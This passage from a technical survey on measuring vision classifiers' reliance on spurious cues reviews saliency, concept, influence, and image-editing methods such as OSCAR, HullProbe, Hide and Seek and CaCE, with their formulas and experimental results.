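A curve that rises and then falls gives two answers for the same explanation score. This can happen with gradients, as in the earlier network whose dog score is 0 and whose cat score comes entirely from a ball. If the ball adds $w$ to the cat score, the probability of cat is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and its gradient with respect to the ball's intensity is $w\,p\,(1-p)$. This gradient is 0 at $w = 0$, peaks at about 0.22 near $w = 1.5$, and then falls towards 0. A gradient of 0.10 could therefore come from a network with $w = 0.42$, where removing the ball lowers the probability by 10 points, or from one with $w = 3.5$, where removing the ball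 lowers the probability by 47 points.

### Using a curve for a different model

To build a curve, the user needs images in which they can change the cue, or at least labels for it. They could also use these to measure the audited network's flip rate or accuracy gap directly. A curve therefore saves work only if it carries over to cases where direct measurement is difficult, for example from a planted cue to a natural one, or from public images to private ones.

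A calibration curve may not transfer to a different bias or dataset. In experiments by Schaaf and colleagues, the AOPC rose when a network learned to rely on a ball but fell when it learned to rely on a background, so a curve made with balls would rank background biases in the wrong order. When Tokas and colleagues tested concept scores with a planted block, the scores from two of the methods rose with the bias on faces but fell as it increased on everyday scenes.

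A user can test whether a curve carries over to new models by building it without one of the network designs, cues or image collections, then using it to estimate how biased the left-out models are. The average error of these estimates, in points of flip rate, is the error to expect for an unfamiliar model.

### Two reference points

The simplest calibration uses only unbiased and strongly biased networks. An explanation that cannot distinguish the two is unlikely to measure degrees of bias in between. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made this comparison for three families of explanation. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, to grade arthritis from knee X-rays and to recognise ten dog breeds. In the biased networks' training data, every image of one class contained a planted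 cue: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

They checked what each network had learned by adding the cue to images that the network did not already assign to the cue's class $j$. If $x'$ is the image with the cue added, their spurious score is

$$\Pr\big[\hat{y}(x') = j \,\big|\, \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big]$$

The score is a flip rate that counts only flips towards the cue's class. A network counted as biased if it scored above 0.85 for one cue, and as unbiased if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. There were five networks of each kind, trained from different random starts.

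For saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They compared maps in three ways:

- To test detection of a known cue, they compared a biased network's maps of images with the cue to an ideal map that marked only the cue. A high value is good.
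- For an unknown cue, they compared the biased and unbiased networks' maps of images without the cue. A high value is bad, because a user who never sees the cue would notice nothing unusual.
- To test for false alarms, they compared the two networks' maps of images with the cue, and also compared the unbiased network's maps to the ideal map. High values are bad here too.

The table shows how closely the maps matched the ideal map when the cue was the hospital tag. In each cell, the first value is for the biased networks and the second for the unbiased ones.

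| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A user who saw a bright tag could not conclude that the network used it, because the maps mark the tag both for biased networks and for networks that hardly respond to it. If the first row of the table were used as a calibration curve, it would rise only from 0.56 to 0.65 on hand X-rays as the spurious score went from below 0.1 to above 0.85, and it would fall on dog images. The largest difference in the table is 0.21, and on dog images no method's difference exceeds 0.07.

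With the blurred background, the maps of biased networks barely resembled the ideal map, even though the experimenters knew where to look. Their similarity to it was 0.13 to 0.21 for hand X-rays and at most 0.35 for dogs. On these images, a user would probably miss a bias that decided most predictions.

The result for unknown cues is harder to interpret. On hand X-rays without a tag, the biased and unbiased networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. On the scale Adebayo and colleagues use, values below 0.4 mean the maps looked rather different. They nevertheless conclude that the maps would not alert a user. Two unbiased networks with different random starts would also produce different maps, so one would need the similarity between those maps as a baseline to know whether the bias made the maps differ more.

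### Concepts and training images

For the second family, Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV. On hand X-rays, they tested concepts for the planted cues and for parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and finger joints. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested those concepts, but it did poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. The scores for the ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between biased and unbiased networks, so a user who had not thought to test for a tag would have missed the network's reliance on it. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

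The third family ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a test image $x_t$ and a training image $x_i$, the influence function is

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives. The formula estimates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted slightly more. It can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a simpler linear model that imitated the network.

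When the test image contained the cue, the top-ranked training images for biased networks contained it more often than those for unbiased networks. This was true for all three cues, including the blur. However, rankings from the biased networks also scored better on a common quality check, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. Someone relying on that check could conclude that the biased network is the better one.

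In all three families, success depended on what the user already suspected. To confirm that a network uses a tag, the user needs images with the tag for a saliency map or influence ranking, and a tag concept for TCAV. With saliency maps and TCAV, the user also has to ask about the class that the tag goes with.

### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed networks. They told one group, but not the other, about possible planted cues. Participants saw predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for use. The table gives the median ratings.

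| Explanation | Unbiased, uninformed | Unbiased, informed | Biased, uninformed | Biased, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the biased networks. Each of the three explanation methods lowered the uninformed group's median rating for biased networks from 4 to 3. With influential images, this may have been general caution, because the rating for unbiased networks fell just as much. The rating for unbiased networks did not fall as much with SmoothGrad or TCAV, so some participants may have noticed a problem without being sure what it was.

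We cannot convert these ratings into a degree of bias. Every biased network in the study had a spurious score above 0.85, so we don't know how people would have rated a network with a score of 0.3.

### A classifier in place of a person

Explanations from biased and unbiased networks may differ in ways that people overlook. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a classifier to predict from an explanation alone which kind of network produced it.

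Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The networks had to recognise the shape, and one class came with a planted cue: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased networks from different random starts. They then trained a classifier to distinguish biased from unbiased networks, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 60 networks with new images. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

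The score has a basis in information theory. For an ideal classifier, the cross-entropy loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the explanations of the biased and unbiased networks. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers usually fell too far short of the ideal for this formula, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. Accuracy has the same meaning for every type of explanation, whereas the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues have different units for maps, concepts and training images.

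The table shows results for Integrated Gradients maps, influential training images (found with TracInCP) and concepts extracted from the activations.

| Images and cue | Saliency maps | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
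| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every value is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right with saliency maps, even for noise, which has no location. Its accuracy was also at least 0.98 on images that had no cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could use. On dSprites, accuracy on the same kind of image was only 0.59 to 0.69.

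They also question the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with artificial maps, an ideal map scored 1.000 on the measure for known cues, but a map of pure noise still scored 0.965. The classifier's accuracy was 0.82 for the ideal map and 0.51 for the noise map, which correctly indicates that the noise map contained no information. SSIM depends on how one scales the maps, so the problem may be less severe for real ones. Even so, part of the similarity between an unbiased network's map and the ideal map could be an artefact of the measure.

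Cardozo and colleagues describe the cue as unknown, but the classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which the experimenters had trained with that cue. An auditor who did not suspect the cue, a corner square, could not train those networks. It is also unclear whether the classifier detects reliance on the cue. The biased and unbiased networks learned from different images, which could change the general texture or strength of their maps, and the classifier could be responding to those differences instead.

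### From detecting bias to estimating its degree

A classifier can score perfectly on this test even if the maps don't show how biased a network is. For example, if a pattern appears in the maps once a network's flip rate passes 5% and doesn't change after that, a classifier could separate unbiased networks from strongly biased ones every time, but it couldn't distinguish a flip rate of 10% from one of 90%.

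Estimating the degree of bias would require reference networks spread over the whole range, perhaps 20 at each of ten levels instead of 100 at each end. A regression model would then predict the measured flip rate, replacing the classifier that predicts a yes-or-no label. If the flip rates are evenly spread from 0 to 100%, always guessing 50% gives an average error of 25 percentage points, so a useful estimator has to do much better.

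Some test networks should have flip rates that are missing from the training set, to check whether the estimator can interpolate between levels. The series should also contain networks that reach the same flip rate in different ways, for example through a weaker correlation in the training data or through a training method that suppresses the cue. Otherwise the estimator might learn to recognise how a network was trained rather than how biased it is. Using many explanations from one network can reduce the noise in its estimate, but each network is still only one example of a degree of bias, so 14,000 maps from 140 networks provide 140 examples.

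### Comparing maps with those of a gender classifier

OSCAR, the method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, needs only two reference models to audit a network. One is a baseline trained for the same task on data in which the label is roughly unrelated to the cue, such as a person's gender. The other is trained to predict the cue. If the audited network relies on gender, its saliency maps should be shifted from the baseline's toward the gender network's.

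For each network, OSCAR divides the saliency map of every test image into blocks, averages the values in each block, and ranks the blocks from most to least important. The median rank of each block over all the images gives the network's profile. Let $R^{T}$, $R^{G}$ and $R^{B}$ be the profiles of the audited, gender and baseline networks. OSCAR uses linear regression to predict $R^{T}$ and $R^{G}$ from $R^{B}$, and keeps what the regression cannot explain, the residuals $e^{T}$ and $e^{G}$. The score is their correlation over all blocks $r$, known as the partial correlation:

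$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r e^{T}_r\, e^{G}_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r (e^{T}_r)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r (e^{G}_r)^2}}$$

A block in the lower face might rank 20 places higher than the baseline predicts in the audited network, and 50 places higher in the gender network. The product of these two differences is positive, so the block raises the score. A map of each block's product shows where the two networks agree. The method works even when people can't recognise the cue, which is an advantage for brain scans and X-rays.

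The experiments covered blond hair and gender in photographs of faces, effusion and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. When nearly all the training images followed the biased rule, the scores were high:

| Images | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Brain scans | 0.89 | not tested |

The team also calculated the score for their graded series of networks, and it fell as the share of training images that broke the rule rose to 40%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a calibration curve. Without the baseline correction, the correlation between the audited and gender networks was much less informative, and for chest X-rays it hardly changed. So the method needs the baseline network as well as the gender network.

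However, the curves differ between datasets. For faces, the score went from strongly positive to negative, while for X-rays it fell to about zero. A score of zero would therefore indicate a nearly balanced training set for X-rays but a more skewed one for faces. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* attributes the difference to gender cues, which sit in particular parts of a face but are spread widely across a chest X-ray. Each point on the curves comes from a single training run, although the score was stable across face networks retrained from 100 random starts.

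The curve may not carry over between designs either. On the most skewed face data, worst-group accuracy was 20.8% for ResNet50 and 17.2% for InceptionV3. InceptionV3 was therefore slightly more biased by this measure, but its score was lower, at 0.85 compared with 0.96 for ResNet50. Someone using a curve made from ResNet50 networks would underestimate the bias of InceptionV3.

### Direction without size

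OSCAR's formula limits how well it can measure the degree of bias, because a partial correlation describes the direction in which the audited network's profile departs from the baseline's but not the size of the departure. If $R^{T} = R^{B} + \varepsilon\, e^{G}$, the residual $e^{T}$ equals $\varepsilon\, e^{G}$ and the score is exactly 1 for any positive $\varepsilon$, however small.

In practice, profiles also contain deviations unrelated to gender. If these are independent of $e^{G}$ and have a standard deviation $\sigma$ when that of $e^{G}$ is 1, the expected score is about

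$$\rho \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the score is 0.71 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.95 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 0.995 at $\varepsilon = 1$, so it rises steeply at first and then levels off as the departure grows. A noisier network (larger $\sigma$) gets a lower score for the same departure. Ranking the blocks removes differences in scale between networks, but discards the amount of attribution each block received.

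A test on face images supports the claim that the marked regions affect the predictions. The team reduced the influence of regions linked to gender and increased that of regions linked to hair, with strengths tuned on other test images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for ResNet50 and from 17.2% to 38.0% for InceptionV3. With shuffled maps, the averages were 21.1% and 27.1%. On chest X-rays, the real maps changed worst-group accuracy by only a few points, with a slight drop for InceptionV3, even though the original scores were 0.91 and 0.79. A high score therefore did not guarantee that changing the marked regions would reduce the bias.

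Like Tong and Kagal's metric M3, OSCAR requires gender labels. These labels are enough to calculate worst-group accuracy directly, but OSCAR's maps also indicate where the cue may be.

### One score for each image

A network may use a cue in different places in different images, which the median over a whole dataset would hide. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates OSCAR's partial correlation separately for each image, along with a task score that compares the audited network with the baseline after removing what the gender network explains. It then groups images with similar patterns.

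They tested the method with a ResNet50 and a vision transformer on five image collections: the faces and chest X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue samples from different hospitals, and skin lesions from different sources. The main experiments use only one biased training mix per collection, so they do not show how the score changes with the degree of bias.

Some baseline networks were also considerably biased. On the tissue samples, the baseline ResNet50's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst combinations of class and cue, compared with 40 points for the audited ResNet50. If both networks use the cue in the same regions, the regression removes part of the bias that the score should detect.

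Achara and colleagues tested the maps by covering the regions they marked. Covering the task regions usually did much more damage than covering the cue's regions. For ResNet50 on faces, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups grew by 42 points when the task regions were covered and by about 1 point when the cue's regions were. If the cue's regions contained the evidence behind the bias, covering them should have reduced the gap. This clearly happened for ResNet50 on chest X-rays, where the gap fell by 6 to 12 points, but the gap grew for birds and tissue samples. Covering a region gives the network an unnatural image, so this test is not conclusive.

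In a further experiment, Achara and colleagues changed each network in five steps. The results give a rough check of whether the score and the gap change together. At the first step, they weakened the activations in the cue's regions and strengthened those in the task regions. At each later step, they recalculated the maps and weakened the activations in the cue's regions again. They guided the changes either with maps averaged over groups of similar images or with each image's own map. The table shows the average score and the remaining gap for the vision transformer after the first and fifth steps. The gaps are calculated from the published reductions.

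| Images | Score, group maps | Gap, group maps | Score, image maps | Gap, image maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.110 to −0.025 | 19.7 to 13.9 | 0.112 to −0.024 | 20.6 to 22.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.062 to 0.003 | 24.1 to 16.6 | 0.035 to −0.087 | 30.4 to 24.3 |
| Birds | 0.036 to −0.019 | 31.9 to 23.9 | 0.022 to −0.074 | 38.2 to 39.0 |
| Tissue samples | 0.058 to 0.051 | 28.5 to 25.0 | 0.002 to −0.096 | 29.8 to 29.9 |
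| Skin lesions | 0.079 to 0.078 | 30.8 to 31.7 | 0.011 to −0.072 | 30.8 to 34.1 |

With group maps, the score and the gap both fell in four of the five collections. With image maps, the score fell in all five, but the gap shrank only for chest X-rays. The two face networks ended with almost the same score, −0.025 and −0.024, but gaps of 13.9 and 22.6 points. Achara and colleagues warn that the effects may be unstable once the average score is negative, and these altered networks may behave differently from normally trained ones.

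The scores are not comparable between collections either. After the first step with group maps, the face collection had the highest score and the smallest gap, while the bird collection had the lowest score and the largest gap. Ranking these networks by score would have made the least biased one look the most biased.

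## Measuring reliance by changing the image

Someone who can change the cue in a picture can measure a model's reliance on it by running the model on both versions and counting how many decisions change. This doesn't require a scale built from reference models. The edit is the hard part, because it can affect the output in ways unrelated to the cue.

### The procedure

The user first names the cue. "The hull" and "the colour of the hull" require different edits and can give very different results. The user then chooses an edit, such as recolouring the cue, covering it, replacing it with the same part from another picture, or having a generative model redraw the picture with only the cue changed.

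All of these edits can leave traces, such as seams or flat patches, that change the output by themselves. A control edit leaves similar traces without misleading the model. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses such controls for models that process both pictures and text. To measure reliance on writing in the picture, the misleading edit pastes in a sentence that denies the presence of an object, and the control edit pastes in one that agrees. The reliance is the difference between the two error rates:

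$$R = \Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading edit}] - \Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{control edit}]$$

Both edits cover part of the picture with text, so the subtraction removes the effect of covering it. But the agreeing sentence may also help the model, so $R$ can be larger than the damage relative to the unedited picture. In tests on two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

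The user then averages the results over many pictures and calculates an interval. Suppose the misleading edit flips 60 of 200 decisions and the control edit flips 24. The corrected flip rate is 30% minus 12%, or 18 percentage points. To get the interval, the user can draw 200 pictures at random from the same 200, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference, repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results. The interval would run from about 10 to 26 points if the two edits flip unrelated pictures, and would be narrower if they tend to flip the same ones. A user who tolerates 15 points would need more pictures to decide whether the model is acceptable, because 15 lies inside the interval.

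### Swapping the parts of a ship

HullProbe, the method of Mohammad and Younis, applies this procedure to networks that recognise 26 types of ship. It divides the hull and superstructure of each ship lengthwise into forward, middle and aft thirds, which gives six parts. A program can replace any part with the same part of another ship, the donor. It stretches the donor's part to fit the original outline and fills any gaps, so the silhouette, water and sky stay the same.

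With six parts there are $2^6 = 64$ patterns of swapped and original parts, including the unchanged ship, and HullProbe runs the network on all of them. Let $z$ be a list of six zeros and ones, with a one for each part that comes from donor $d$. Let $F_d(z)$ be $+1$ if the network still predicts the ship's true type and $-1$ if it does not. The influence of part $p$ is

$$\mathrm{Inf}_p = \mathbb{E}_d\,\Pr_z\big[F_d(z) \neq F_d(z \oplus e_p)\big]$$

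where $z \oplus e_p$ is the same pattern with only part $p$ switched. The 64 patterns form 32 pairs that differ only in that part. If the network is right for one pattern and wrong for the other in 8 of the 32 pairs, the part has an influence of 0.25 for that donor.

Testing all the patterns also reveals parts that can substitute for each other, like the clear cat and the marker in the earlier example. If a ship had only two such parts, swapping either one alone would not change the decision. Each would still have an influence of 0.5, because swapping it changes the decision when the other is already swapped.

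But the influence is also 0.5 if the network needs both parts, and in that case any single swap changes the decision. Influence is therefore not the same as the flip rate from one change to a real photograph. To distinguish the two cases, one can calculate the interaction

$$I = g_{00} - g_{10} - g_{01} + g_{11}$$

where $g$ is the share of correct decisions and each subscript is 1 if that part is swapped. The interaction is −1 if either part is enough and +1 if the network needs both. In the real ships, the separate effects of the six parts accounted for 63% of the variation between patterns, and adding the interactions between pairs brought this to 80%. The parts' effects therefore mostly added up, but not entirely.

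### What the control removes

A swapped hull may change the decision because it belongs to another type of ship, or because it has visible seams and stretched textures. As a control, Mohammad and Younis repeat every swap with a donor of the same type as the original ship and subtract the result:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_p^{\text{corr}} = \mathrm{Inf}_p^{\text{other type}} - \mathrm{Inf}_p^{\text{same type}}$$

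The measurement uses four donors of other types and two of the same type for each ship. This requires 64 × 6 = 384 runs of the network per ship, which take a few seconds on one graphics card. The table shows the results for 277 ships.

| Part | Donor of another type | Donor of the same type | Corrected influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, forward | 0.137 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Hull, middle | 0.211 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
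| Hull, aft | 0.138 | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Superstructure, forward | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.043 |
| Superstructure, middle | 0.284 | 0.177 | 0.107 |
| Superstructure, aft | 0.153 | 0.113 | 0.040 |

The average influence falls from 0.18 to 0.06, so about two thirds of the parts' apparent importance came from the editing and from ordinary differences between ships of the same type. Skipping the control would have tripled the estimate of the network's sensitivity to the parts' class-specific appearance.

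The subtraction is only correct if both kinds of swap leave traces that affect the model equally. To test this, Mohammad and Younis used donors with poorly matching shapes on 61 ships. The swaps looked worse, but the hull's share of the corrected influence rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. This supports the assumption, although a mismatch that occurs only between different types of ship could still distort the result.

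The control can also remove part of what the user wants to measure. If a network relied on the hull's colour, and colours varied as much within each type as between types, swaps within a type would flip as many decisions as swaps between types, and the corrected influence would be zero even though the network relied on colour. Recolouring the hull is a better edit for such a cue, and Mohammad and Younis used it for their planted tints.

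### Checking the measurement against planted cues

To test whether swapping parts correctly measures a known reliance, Mohammad and Younis planted a cue in the hull. The superstructure determined each training picture's label, and they grafted on one of two fixed hulls so that the hull agreed with the label 90% of the time. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of three pairs of hulls, five training methods and three random starts. They then swapped the two hulls in the test pictures and recorded the flip rate.

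With ordinary training, the flip rate averaged 56% and worst-group accuracy was 20%. With DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, they were 12% and 65%. Over all 45 networks, the correlation between flip rate and worst-group accuracy was −0.94. The networks are not independent observations, because they share hulls and training methods, but an interval that allows for shared training runs is still narrow, from −0.96 to −0.92. Some of this correlation is expected, because swapping the hull of a ship with a common combination of hull and label produces a ship with a rare combination. The two measures therefore partly count the same errors.

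A separate test with one pair of hulls also used a third hull, which the networks had never seen, as the replacement. Ordinary training had a flip rate of 79% with the familiar hull and 23% with the new one, while DFR had rates of 8% and 12%. Ordinary training therefore led to about ten times as many flips as DFR with the familiar hull, but only about twice as many with the new one. A flip rate measures reliance under a particular change, so it is meaningful only if the user also states what replaced the cue.

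Mohammad and Younis also planted colour cues of different strengths in photographs of cars. The strong cue was a tint on all painted parts, the medium cue a tint on the background, and the weak cue a small watermark in a corner. Recolouring the strong, medium and weak cues flipped 82%, 30% and 5% of the decisions of ordinarily trained networks, whose worst-group accuracies were 9%, 47% and 74%. The measured reliance increased with the intended strength. However, the cues differed in size and place as well as in their correlation with the label, so the test did not vary the strength of a single cue. Mohammad and Younis also validated only recolouring on cars; they validated the part swaps on ships.

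### Sensitivity without control of the decision

On the ordinary ship photographs, the three hull parts together received 46% of the corrected influence (interval 41 to 52%), but the network rarely predicted the hull's type when it conflicted with the superstructure's. Mohammad and Younis tested this by grafting a hull of another type onto ships while keeping the superstructure, for example putting a container ship's hull on a tanker. In 476 such conflicts, the network predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time, the hull's type 4.8% of the time, and a third type in the remaining cases.

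A foreign hull therefore tends to weaken the evidence for the right type without creating much evidence for the wrong one. The 4.8% is the relevant figure for a user who fears that a ship could pass for a particular other type by changing its hull. If the user needs the ship to be recognised at all, the relevant figure is the 27% of conflicts in which the network got the type wrong.

The hull's share also depends on how it is measured. Moving the superstructure's boundary by three pixels lowered the share from 0.51 to 0.46 in one direction and raised it to 0.61 in the other. Errors in the learned boundaries had less effect than these shifts suggest, since replacing those boundaries with human annotations on 194 ships changed the share by only 0.01. The choice of ships had a larger effect. The share was 0.46 on the 277 ships but 0.39 in a later comparison with about 70 ships per network, so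 only values from the same pictures are comparable.

In that comparison, Mohammad and Younis tested five training methods meant to reduce bias or improve robustness without labels for the cue. None reduced the hull's share, which changed by 0.002 to 0.022. A sixth method, which pasted ships onto other backgrounds during training, raised the share by 0.069. With three random starts per method, the comparison could reliably detect only changes of about 0.04 or more, so a small reduction could have been missed. Mohammad and Younis advise readers to trust the direction of a comparison but not a gap of 0.03 to 0.05.

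The hull's share could stay the same even if reliance on every part fell, so they also checked the hull's raw influence. It had not fallen noticeably either. The methods might also have merely changed which ships the networks classified correctly. To rule this out, they repeated the test on a fixed set of 104 ships, measured the probability of the true type instead of flips, and got the same result.

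HullProbe suits rigid, elongated objects that have the same parts and appear from similar angles. The number of patterns doubles with each added part, so eight parts would need 1,536 runs per picture with the same number of donors. For animals or people, whose pose varies, a program would first have to find matching parts.

### Hiding a concept by name

*Hide and Seek* needs only the name of a concept and a collection of pictures. It uses SigLIP, a model that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors. For the concept "smiling", the method turns a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" into a vector and selects the 50 pictures whose vectors are most similar to it.

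The program then divides each picture into patches and hides those whose similarity to the description is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which is about 7% of them. The program can fill the hidden patches in seven ways, including blur, black, white, noise and a change of hue. For each picture, it chooses the fill that shifts the picture's vector most closely in the direction of the concept. The local attribution is the class probability before the patches are hidden minus the probability afterward.

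The global score is the average of these drops, $\bar{\Delta}_c$, divided by their standard deviation $s_c$:

$$\text{Score}(c) = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_c}{s_c}$$

Tokas and colleagues divide by the standard deviation to give low scores to concepts with erratic results, for example because SigLIP did not find the right region. But this division also makes the score unsuitable for measuring how much the model relies on a concept. Suppose hiding eyeglasses lowers the probability by 0.40 in half of the pictures and doesn't change it in the rest. The average drop is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.20, and the score is 1. If hiding an earring lowers the probability by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, its score is 2, so the earring ranks above eyeglasses even though its average effect is a tenth as large.

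Like the rescaling of saliency maps, the division hides differences between networks in the size of the drop. The scores are therefore suitable at best for ranking concepts within one network, which is how Tokas and colleagues recommend using them. The average drop before the division is more useful for estimating the degree of bias, provided it is reported with its interval.

Hide and Seek has no control edit, so the drop includes any effect of the patch itself. Hiding equally large regions elsewhere in the same pictures would measure that effect. The 50 pictures are the clearest examples of the concept, so the drop may be smaller in typical ones.

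The method works with any model whose output can be turned into a number. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten captioning models, using the total probability of male words minus that of female words as the output. Hiding a tie lowered this difference in nine of the ten. Once the program has prepared the pictures, testing another model takes little time. In one comparison, the first network took 238 seconds and a second network would add 6, while TCAV would need about 350 seconds for each.

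A user should sometimes hide a cue in several places at once. For example, one model outlines crop fields using two satellite images of the same area, one from planting time and one from the harvest. Hiding areas of mixed cultivation in either image alone had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect.

### Generating the missing picture

Hiding a region does not work for gender, which has no single place in a picture. The ideal edit would replace a male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity that such edits would measure:

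$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means setting the concept to be present while leaving the other concepts unchanged. Without the $do$, the formula would compare ordinary images with and without the concept, which can differ in many other ways. The formula gives what statisticians call an average treatment effect. Like an accuracy gap, it can be close to zero if opposite effects on different images cancel out.

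Goyal and colleagues show the difference with pictures of horizontal and vertical bars. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

They trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) for pictures they could not edit directly. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder reconstructs the picture from that code and labels for the class and the concept. Changing only the concept's label produces a counterfactual picture. One version of their method uses only the decoder and creates both pictures from random codes. The other encodes a real picture and compares it with its generated counterpart.

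They tested both versions on photographs of bathrooms and showers, using a pasted object as the cue. They knew the cue's true effect because they could add the object or leave it out. They chose these two similar scenes because networks ignored the object when scenes were easy to tell apart. The table shows four networks trained with different shares of pictures containing the object.

| Object in bathrooms / showers | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Difference without editing | TCAV |
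|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The decoder-only estimates are within about 0.06 of the true effects, so they rank the networks correctly and also show roughly how biased each one is. TCAV also ranks the networks correctly, but its score rises only from 0.94 to 1.00 while the true effect more than doubles. The version that encodes real pictures gives estimates of half the true effect or less for the two most biased networks. Goyal and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps the code still contained traces of the object, so changing the label did not remove it completely.

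On coloured digits, both versions estimated the true effects to within 0.005. On faces, where the cue was blond hair, the encoder version differed from the reference by at most 0.01, and the decoder-only version by up to 0.09. But the reference came from StarGAN, another generative model, so the face test measures only how closely the results from two generators match.

A generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier. If nearly all nurses in its training pictures are women, changing a doctor's gender might also change the white coat, and the measured effect of gender would then include the effect of the coat. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a strong effect. The second uses a random label, which should have no effect. On the digits, the first check gave an effect of 0.152, close to the maximum of 0.2,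 and the second gave 0.003. Failing either check suggests that the estimates are substantially wrong, but estimates that pass both may still be wrong.

### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so something always has to replace a hidden region. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and turns each into a vector called a token, and it can process a picture with some tokens missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used this to measure influence without a fill. They removed each of a picture's 196 tokens in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell:

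$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

They then divided the average influence of the tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average influence of those inside. They also divided the largest influence outside the box by the largest influence inside it. They interpreted a ratio above 1 as evidence of a spurious correlation, and a larger ratio as evidence of a stronger one.

Kang and colleagues compared three networks of the same design on 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three classified correctly. The second ratio averaged 0.64 for a network trained with labels throughout. The other two networks had first learned from unlabelled pictures, and the ratio averaged 0.35 for the one trained with a method called DINO and 0.68 for the one trained with a method called MAE. So the way a network learns can affect how much it uses an object's surroundings, even when the design stays the same.

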